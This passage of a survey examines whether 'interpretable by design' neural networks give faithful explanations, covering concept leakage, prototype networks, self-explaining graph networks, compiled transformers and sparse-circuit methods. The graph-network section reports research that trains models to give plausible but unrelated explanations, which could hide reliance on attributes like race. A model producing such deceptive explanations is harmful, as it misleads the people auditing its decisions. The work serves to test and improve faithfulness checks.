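| Self-explaining graph network | The selected part of the graph | The part that selects it and the part that classifies it |

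### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models to identify birds and to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The bird model works in two steps.

1. A deep image network, the concept predictor, takes a photograph and outputs a score for each of 112 attributes, such as black wings.
2. A single linear layer, the label predictor, takes those 112 scores and nothing else, and computes a score for each of 200 species.

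The label predictor is a logistic regression, so each attribute's contribution to a species' score can be calculated exactly. But the design does not show how the concept predictor classified the wings as black. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined that step with post-hoc methods and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. In the X-ray model, even the label predictor was a small neural network, though it had only ten inputs.

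The training data must include the true concepts as well as the labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. Independent training fits the label predictor to the true concepts, and sequential training fits it to the concept predictor's outputs. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

$$\text{label loss}+\lambda\times\text{concept loss}$$

The jointly trained bird model was wrong on 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and about 24% for the other two versions. On X-rays, all three versions did slightly better than an ordinary network.

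A user can also correct a concept and rerun the label predictor. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten X-ray concepts with a radiologist's values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model whose small $\lambda$ put little weight on getting the concepts right, corrections slightly increased the error.

### Information in the decimals

Suppose two bird species have equally red wings, and a model has the single concept "red wings". The concept predictor outputs 0.62 for every bird of species A and 0.68 for every bird of species B. Both numbers are above 0.5, so the concept is correct for every bird. The label predictor then computes

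$$\text{log-odds of B}=100\,(c-0.65)$$

| Concept score $c$ | Log-odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 0.68 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 1, after a person's correction | 35 | almost 1 |

The model tells the species apart even though wing colour doesn't distinguish them. Something else in the photograph, perhaps the beak, must have moved the score from 0.62 to 0.68, and the explanation doesn't mention it. The weight of 100 would also lead a reader to think that red wings are strong evidence for species B. If an expert looks at a bird of species A and correctly changes 0.62 to 1, the model becomes almost certain that the bird is species B.

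Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that the scores $\hat c$ give about the label $y$ beyond what the yes-or-no concepts $c$ give:

$$\text{leakage}=I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid c,\hat c)$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty. If the two species are equally common, knowing that the wings are red leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, and the decimals remove all of it. The leakage is therefore one bit, the maximum for two species.

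### Tests of leakage

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested whether leakage occurs even when the concepts are useless. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. A model that used only the concepts should have been right 50% of the time, but the trained model was right 69% of the time.

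The training was sequential, so the concept predictor had never seen the odd and even labels. Leakage still occurred because the score for "is a 4" depends on how close an image is to the boundary between 4s and other digits. A 9 usually looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the score contains information about which other digit the image shows.

In a second test, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had only two of the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance with AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The true values of the two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of the two concept scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where chance is 0.5.

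Adding an unlabelled score to hold the missing concept did not help, because the score did not consistently come to represent that concept. Removing the correlations between concepts did not help either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

The obvious remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the label predictor, as in the hard concept bottleneck models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Rounding would remove the leak completely in the example with red wings, but it works less well with many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about the digits than one might expect. Twenty such concepts have over a million possible combinations.

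### Training against leakage and correcting concepts

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty for information about the label in the concept scores. The penalty also greatly reduced the information that each score carried about other concepts. However, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that concept scores can be unfaithful without leakage, and that a label predictor can exploit leaked information even when the scores are faithful.

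Other researchers think some leakage is worth keeping. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will make many mistakes unless that information reaches the label predictor some other way. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training the model to predict well when all its concepts have their true values.

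He also argues, less convincingly, that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. A model that uses only rounded concepts may often be wrong about reptiles, but the concepts still account for all its predictions, including the wrong ones.

Correcting a model's own concepts is a useful test because it shows how they affect the output. But people rarely correct every concept, and Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting only some of them can make predictions worse. They chose 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and trained models that also passed the label predictor some numbers with no named concept attached. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders.

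With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss, which reduced this share to 51.4% and barely changed the accuracy. The largest increase in loss was usually small, averaging 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it.

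They suggest that partly corrected concepts are out-of-distribution inputs for the label predictor, just as reviews with missing words are for BERT. If so, a bad response to a correction doesn't prove leakage. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections to the X-ray concepts helped less when the label predictor was linear, although linear predictors are easier to read. They could not explain why.

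### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing it with patches of training images. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) describes how ProtoPNet, an early example, does this:

1. A deep network turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each region.
2. The prototype layer measures the distance from every vector to each stored prototype, which is the vector of a patch from a training image. A shorter distance gives a higher similarity score, and the layer keeps each prototype's highest score.
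3. A final layer combines these scores into a probability for each class.

The user sees a region of the new image next to the training patch it matched. The scores and their weights describe the final step exactly. But a deep network computed the vectors for both the region and the patch, so the user cannot see which shared property made them similar. It could be feather colour, beak shape or something too subtle to notice.

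"This Looks Like That... Does it?" tested whether a network's similarity scores match what people see, using JPEG compression, which reduces an image's file size with little visible change. Compression could drastically lower the score for patches that still looked alike to people. The score therefore depends partly on details that people overlook.

*HIVE* (2021) compared the networks' similarity scores with people's ratings. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in two tasks were −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12), and neither was statistically significant. These p-values imply only about ten data points per task, so the result is weak evidence either way. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, reproduces an example in which ProtoTree gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that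 may look quite different to a person.

Later designs did not reliably close the gap. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared 1,156 pairs of matches from several methods, and only TesNet did at least as well as ProtoPNet. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports that its prototypes resemble the input 17.06% more closely than those of the best earlier method, but this figure comes from automatic scores of visual similarity because a study with people was not feasible.

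A closer visual match makes an explanation more plausible, but the network could still have matched the two photographs by their background texture.

### Graph networks that select a subgraph

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network gives each node a vector and repeatedly updates it with information from the node's neighbours. A self-explaining graph network contains two such networks, an extractor and a classifier. The extractor gives every node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring ones form a subgraph. The classifier then predicts the label from that subgraph, which also serves as the explanation.

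Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, analysed the objectives of several popular training methods. Under idealised conditions, including perfect accuracy, the explanation that best meets these objectives is the smallest subgraph that produces the same prediction when it is the network's only input.

This can make two different classifiers look the same to someone who sees only their explanations. For example, one classifier might check whether a graph has at least one edge, and another whether every node has an edge. Both accept a triangle, and both give a single edge as the explanation, because a single edge is enough for either to accept. When both reject a graph, both give a single node as the explanation.

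The explanations are more useful when the label depends on whether the graph contains a pattern, such as a particular group of atoms. The smallest subgraph then contains the pattern, and restoring other parts of the graph cannot change the prediction. A decision tree's path provides the same kind of guarantee.

### Faithfulness metrics that disagree

Researchers check these explanations with graph versions of the deletion-based metrics. They measure sufficiency by changing the rest of the graph, and necessity, the counterpart of comprehensiveness, by changing the explanation itself.

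Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, proved that an explanation can score very well under one set of allowed changes to the graph and very badly under another. They also scored three networks on artificial graphs, and two of them, LECI and GSAT, switched order depending on the test. When the test could swap everything outside the explanation for part of another graph, LECI had a sufficiency score of 81 and GSAT had 78. When the test only deleted edges, LECI had 82 and GSAT had 84. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the change in ranking.

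Some necessity metrics also ignore how much irrelevant material an explanation contains. Suppose a prediction depends on one edge. One explanation selects only that edge, and another adds nine irrelevant ones. Deleting either entire explanation has the same effect, so both get the same score. Deleting each edge with a fixed probability doesn't help, because the important edge is deleted equally often in both cases.

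Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges. Deleting one edge always removes the important edge from the short explanation, but does so only one time in ten for the long explanation. On an older metric, GSAT explanations with the top 30% of edges scored 18 and those with the top 90% scored 21. On the new metric, they scored 54 and 34.

They also found that the classifier often receives information from outside the explanation. In GSAT and two similar networks, unselected edges keep a small weight, and the final summary covers the whole graph. Forcing those weights to exactly zero raised the faithfulness score of a network called RAGE from 33 to 46 on a set of molecules, without reducing its accuracy. The same change reduced GSAT's accuracy on artificial graphs from 92% to 53%, probably because exact zeros make training difficult.

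### Explanations unrelated to the prediction

Even a classifier that sees only the explanation does not make the explanation faithful, because the extractor still sees the whole graph. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) describe graphs that contain red and blue nodes, plus exactly one green node and one violet node. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. A network can get every label right as follows:

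- The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier outputs 1 for violet and 0 for green.

The explanation is always a green or violet node, although every graph contains both and neither affects the label. The extractor determines the label itself and passes it on as a code, like the 0.62 and 0.68 in the concept bottleneck. Azzolin and colleagues proved that such a network can achieve the best possible loss under the training methods of five published designs, so those methods don't rule it out.

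They then deliberately trained networks to do this by adding a penalty whenever the extractor failed to select a meaningless node they had assigned to the class. The table gives results for GSAT. The last column shows how well its explanations matched the assigned ones (100 is a perfect match).

| Data | Assigned explanation | Normal accuracy (%) | Accuracy after the change (%) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
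| Coloured nodes | Green or violet node | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Handwritten digits | Background pixels | 94.7 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| Molecules | Uninformative atoms | 80.6 | 79.6 | 95.0 |
| Film review sentences | Comma or full stop | 84.0 | 82.6 | 97.2 |

A company could use this method to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race. Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks whose explanations closely matched what people expected, but whose predictions depended on attributes the explanations left out.

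### Whether metrics detect them

These networks provide a rare test of faithfulness metrics because the correct answer is known: a good metric should reject nearly every explanation. Several metrics rejected almost none on at least one dataset. A metric that deletes random edges and one that swaps the rest of the graph failed this way on the coloured nodes, and a metric that keeps only the explanation did so on the sentences.

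For example, a graph with five red and three blue nodes has the label 0, and its explanation is the green node.

| Test | What the extractor now sees | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Delete random edges | 5 red, 3 blue, green, violet | 0, unchanged |
| Keep only the explanation | Green | 0, unchanged |
| Keep the explanation and some other nodes | 2 blue, green, violet | 1, changed |

Deleting edges does not change the number of red and blue nodes. Keeping only the green node leaves zero of each, and the extractor selects green when the numbers are equal. Both tests therefore rate the explanation as perfectly sufficient. Only the third test shows that the prediction depends on the other nodes.

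Azzolin and colleagues turned the third test into a metric called EST (extension sufficiency test). For a graph $G$ with explanation $R$, it looks for the largest change in the prediction $f$ among all the graphs between the two:

$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

The function $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. There are too many such graphs to try them all, so the main experiment gave each metric 50 attempts per explanation. EST rejected about half or more of the explanations wherever another metric had rejected almost none. More attempts raised EST's share to about 65%, while the other metrics either did not improve or levelled off at around 17%.

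EST was clearly better, but it still accepted many explanations unrelated to the prediction. It can also reject a faithful explanation if a partial graph is out of distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider trusting an unfaithful explanation worse than doubting a faithful one.

### Explanations after ordinary training

The same problem can arise without any attempt to deceive. Azzolin and colleagues trained the networks in the usual way, with settings that favoured small explanations, and measured what share of the explanations each metric rejected.

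| Network and data | Accuracy (%) | EST (%) | Keep only the explanation (%) | Delete random edges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, coloured nodes | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| GSAT, sentences | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SMGNN, sentences | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

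On the digits, GSAT selected the digit itself, while SMGNN selected background pixels. On the sentences, SMGNN selected emotional words, as a person might. SMGNN therefore gave good explanations on one dataset and meaningless ones on another, and its accuracy was little help in telling them apart.

A network that is "interpretable by design" can still give unfaithful explanations. At best, the design guarantees that the final part of the network uses only the concepts, similarity scores or subgraph that it receives. These inputs may not mean what they appear to mean, because a deep network computes them and is trained to produce whatever helps the final part predict the label. In a scoring system, by contrast, the inputs are facts such as a patient's age, which the model cannot alter to carry other information.

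One way to reduce the problem is to move part of the task from the deep network to a simpler model. "Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs" pairs a self-explaining network with a simple, readable model that uses the nodes' features and ignores the edges. On the coloured graphs, a model like this could count the red and blue nodes directly. Across three artificial and five real datasets, the combination matched or outperformed ordinary self-explaining networks, and it could recover short rules. The self-explaining part still needs to be checked in each trained network, and a good score is not enough. GSAT got its perfect score on the sentences by selecting the whole sentence every time, which is sufficient for any prediction but doesn't show which words mattered.

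## Neural networks whose workings are known or simplified

A self-explaining network needs checking because training can give its parts meanings that nobody intended. Some researchers avoid this by setting the network's weights by hand or by training its parts to do jobs chosen in advance. Like logistic regression and decision trees, such a network provides a ground-truth explanation, but for a deep model. Other researchers let the network learn its own method but limit it to so few connections that a person may be able to trace them.

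### A transformer compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that change each position separately become feed-forward networks, and operations that select positions and average their values become attention heads.

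Their main example calculates, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". The program has three lines:

1. Set *is_x* to 1 wherever the letter is "x" and to 0 elsewhere.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average *is_x* over the selected positions and call the result *frac_prevs*.

The compiled network stores 14 numbers for each position. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold *is_x* and *frac_prevs*. The table shows what happens to the input "xacx" at each layer.

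| Layer | What it writes | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | Nothing | | | | |
| Feed-forward 1 | *is_x* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | *frac_prevs* | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Feed-forward 2 | Nothing | | | | |

At the last position, the second attention layer gives each letter a weight of 1/4 and outputs (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2. A heat map of these weights would colour all four letters equally, although only the two "x"s add to the total.

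The program specifies how the network computes its output, so a question about the mechanism, such as which layer does the averaging, has only one right answer. The program doesn't determine which feature attribution is right. Deleting the "a" raises the final output from 1/2 to 2/3, while replacing it with another "c" changes nothing. An attribution method could therefore give "a" some importance or none, depending on how it represents a missing letter.

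Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own dimensions. Trained networks often seem to pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing them. The letter-counting network worked about as well with six numbers per position as with 14.

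But compression can change the method a network uses. A compressed network for sorting numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. It seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for every possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

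### Planting a circuit by training

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train new transformers to contain a chosen circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a given task. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 networks. Tracr programs supplied 85 of the circuits, and the other is a simplified version of one that researchers found in GPT-2 for indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Ann and Bob arrived, Bob gave the book to" with "Ann".

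The training method runs the network on two inputs and copies the activity of one component from the second run into the first. For example, the letter-counting program's final output for "xacx" is 1/2, but it becomes 3/4 if the program takes *is_x* from "xxxa". When the network runs on "xacx" first and "xxxa" second, the training therefore penalises it unless copying the matching component's activity also produces 3/4.

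An earlier version of the method used only the first penalty, so components outside the circuit could still influence the output. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies when copying any of those components moves the output away from 1/2. They trained their 16 main networks until every validation example passed both tests. The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the task, and the other components may still add a constant to the output.

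Researchers can use networks with known, planted circuits to test methods that search for circuits. Earlier work had left it unclear whether an automatic method called ACDC was better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. On these circuits, ACDC beat the version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching, a faster method based on gradients, did poorly, but a version that uses integrated gradients came close to ACDC.

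When a network's circuit is known, researchers can also detect explanations that predict its outputs correctly but misdescribe how it computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders, a popular tool for tracing circuits, on a small network that computes known logical functions. The tool could represent a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step calculations, which matched the network's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps.

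### Molecule networks with hand-set rules

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, use known networks to test feature attributions. They set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand, each to detect one chemical pattern in a molecule. The nodes are atoms, and the message from one atom to a neighbour is a product:

$$\text{message}=(\text{sender fits})\times(\text{receiver fits})\times(\text{bond fits})$$

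Each factor is 1 if the atom or bond is of the required kind and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the messages each atom receives, subtracts a threshold and replaces a negative result with 0. With a threshold of 3, for example, the result for a nitrogen atom is positive only if it has four carbon neighbours. Later layers combine these results to detect larger patterns.

One of the smallest patterns is a carbon atom with exactly one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen atom and a single bond to some other atom. The correct explanation consists of those three atoms (hydrogens are not nodes) in every copy of the pattern in the molecule. Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on molecules that contained its pattern and on more than five million that did not, many of them near misses, and found no errors. So if an explanation highlights the wrong atoms, the reason cannot be that the network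 learned a shortcut.

The final step has two versions. One takes the strongest match anywhere in the molecule, and the other converts the result to exactly 0 or 1. Both classify perfectly. The table gives the average AUROC (also called AUC) for ranking atoms in the pattern above atoms outside it.

| Explanation method | Strongest match | Exactly 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
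| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

In the second version, the output stays at 1 under small changes, so every atom has a gradient of zero and the gradient method drops to chance. In the first version, the gradient reaches only one copy of the pattern, even if the molecule contains several. A method's score can therefore depend heavily on a design detail that doesn't change any classifications.

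PGExplainer trains a small network to produce explanations, and for the three-atom pattern this network learned a shortcut. It relied on the double bond to oxygen and did not use the single bond, because molecules with the double bond nearly always have the single bond too. In the rare molecules with only the double bond, it highlighted atoms that were not part of the pattern.

### Where integrated gradients goes wrong

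With the second version of the final step, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns. For one of the other three, it misranked atoms in 173 of 1,137 molecules. That pattern includes a nitrogen atom with either three or four carbon neighbours, and the network uses a separate route for each case.

In one of these molecules, the nitrogen has a fourth carbon neighbour that is not part of the pattern. At each of its steps, integrated gradients multiplies all the features by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A message is a product of three scaled features, so its strength is $\alpha^3$, and the detector for four carbon neighbours has the value

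$$\max(0,\;4\alpha^3-3)$$

This stays at 0 until $\alpha$ is about 0.91, then rises to 0.65 at $\alpha=0.97$ and 1 at $\alpha=1$. During the rise, strengthening the extra carbon also strengthens the detector and, through later layers, the output. Integrated gradients adds up these effects and attributes more of the output to the extra carbon than to two atoms that belong to the pattern.

The network detects the pattern whether the extra carbon is fully present or fully absent. If the carbon is only partly present, neither route works properly and the output can fall to 0. Integrated gradients therefore measures the network's actual behaviour, but on inputs that no molecule could produce. Deleting words or blacking out pixels causes the same out-of-distribution problem.

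Matuszek and colleagues then built a network to make integrated gradients fail. It detects the same three-atom pattern but has six layers instead of one. The extra layers pass on an atom's signal only if that atom has a neighbour. Nearly every atom has one, so the condition does not change the predictions for real molecules. However, it makes every signal depend on neighbouring atoms while integrated gradients scales up the features. The share of perfect rankings fell from 100% to 7.6%.

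### What AUROC and fidelity leave out

The average AUROC for that network was still 0.97, which would normally be considered excellent, even though more than nine in ten of the explanations failed to rank every atom in the pattern above all the atoms outside it.

Matuszek and colleagues also proved how AUROC relates to two fidelity scores, which are graph versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If a molecule's AUROC is 1, some cut-off selects exactly the correct atoms. Removing those atoms changes the output from 1 to 0, and keeping only them leaves it at 1, so both fidelity scores are perfect. The proof works because, in these networks, deleting an atom has the same effect as if it had never been there, which isn't guaranteed in most trained networks.

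However, an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be incorrect. Selecting the whole molecule also gets perfect scores, just as selecting the whole sentence did for GSAT. Preferring smaller selections fixes this if the pattern occurs once. But if a molecule contains two separate copies of the three-atom pattern, the correct explanation has six atoms, while one complete copy plus one atom from the other gets the same fidelity scores with only four.

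Like rank correlation, AUROC depends only on the order of the attributions. It is 1 if the correct atoms all score 0.51 and the rest all score 0.49, but a chemist who did not already know the pattern would have no reason to put the cut-off between those two numbers.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make transformers easier to understand by limiting their connections. They trained the models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many neurons.

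They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. In one, the model must close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. They extracted a circuit for each task as follows:

1. Attach an on-off switch to every node. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads or writes information.
2. Hold every switched-off node at its average activity over the training data.
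3. Train the switches to keep both the errors on the task and the number of active nodes low.
4. Once the circuit reaches a set level of performance, count its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct completion. The interpretability score is the average number of edges across the tasks, and lower is better. Circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

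The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues tested a prediction based on a circuit for closing lists. The circuit detects whether one list is inside another by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If the threshold were 0.15, for example, two open brackets in ten tokens would give 0.2, and the model would correctly close two lists. The same two brackets in 20 tokens would give only 0.1, so the model should wrongly close just one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for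 an explanation than the small size of its circuit.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a model as capable as the best dense ones.

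The number of edges in a circuit is only a rough measure of how well people understand it. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some nodes in other circuits still took part in several unrelated tasks.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits could do the tasks alone and that the model did badly without them. These are the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, applied inside the network. The researchers acknowledge that passing both tests does not fully establish faithfulness.

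Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable. But the extraction method can also assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned. It found one for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. That circuit needed only about 30 nodes to be right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she".

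In another test, the model completed sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori trained the switches only on sentences with one male and one female name. In these sentences, the right pronoun both matches the gender of the first name and is the opposite of the second name's gender, so either rule works. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 circuits that met the performance target gave the right pronoun almost no probability there.

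Nodes could also change meaning between a circuit and the full model. One node responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full model.

Drori held switched-off nodes at zero instead of their average because this usually produced smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. The results therefore show that a method that rewards small circuits can favour misleading ones, but not that Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong. A commenter on Drori's post suggests switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, because switching them all off can hide important effects that cancel out. The EST metric for graph networks relies on a similar idea.

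Finding the right components is not enough either. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. All 26 attention heads in the known circuit for indirect object identification remained, but the heads that normally promote the correct name now worked against it, and the model was right only 17.7% of the time. Someone who checked only that the heads were present would have concluded that the circuit was intact.

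Claims that two models share a circuit are similarly fragile. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The circuits overlapped a great deal when the researchers compared the ten most important attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. When they compared groups of connections, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

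### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from individual weights rather than a task. They asked whether a short description could identify when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules describing that text. One rule might be that the weight matters after verbs of speaking.

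They then turned the weight back on only where the rule applies:

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{loss with the weight on only where the rule applies}-\text{normal loss}}{\text{loss without the weight}-\text{normal loss}}$$

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If the loss is 2.002 with the weight on only where the rule applies, this recovers 0.8 of the weight's effect. If the loss is 2.009 with the weight on only where the rule does not apply, recovery is 0.1. The rule's score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text, so that it cannot pass by covering nearly everything.

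The table gives the share of nonzero feed-forward weights that passed. The stricter test required a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Testing on new text made the largest difference for the dense models, because nearly all of their apparently good rules failed. Pythia looked about a third as interpretable as the best sparse model on the original text, but less than a thirtieth as interpretable on new text. The results support the idea that sparse weights are easier to describe, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it does.

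### Automatic scores and random transformers

In a dense model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's vector as a combination of a few active units from a very large set. These units are the internal features, and there can be tens of thousands of them, so language models do most of the describing and grading:

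1. Collect the passages in which a feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the active tokens have in common.
3. Show the description to a language model, along with passages in which some tokens are marked, and ask whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.
4. Score the answers with AUROC.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high interpretability score depends on anything the transformer has learned. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained sparse autoencoders on the trained model and on several versions with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. As a control, they replaced each token's vector in the trained model's input with random noise, so the same token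 had a different vector each time it appeared.

The control scored close to chance. The trained and random models got similar scores, and for the largest model their results overlapped. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

The explanations of the random models may still be accurate, as with the untrained BERT classifiers. A random transformer turns the word "river" into a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "river", and a language model can easily describe it. The score measures whether a description predicts when a feature is active, so a description can score well even if the feature is neither complex nor useful.

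Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They measured this spread by entropy, which is 0 bits if a feature responds to one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. It stayed lower in the random models, whose features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. However, the noise control also had high entropy, so entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction.

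The result does not hold in every experiment. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which automatic scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. The gap was also clearer in Heap and colleagues' own smallest models than in their largest. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are rare and tied to particular words, so a random network can preserve them.

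They recommend routinely comparing scores with those from a random model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also examines whether autoencoders beat random baselines. Another approach is to measure a feature's effect on the model's predictions, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did for weights, because a feature can be accurately described and still have no effect on the output.

### From artificial networks to ordinary ones

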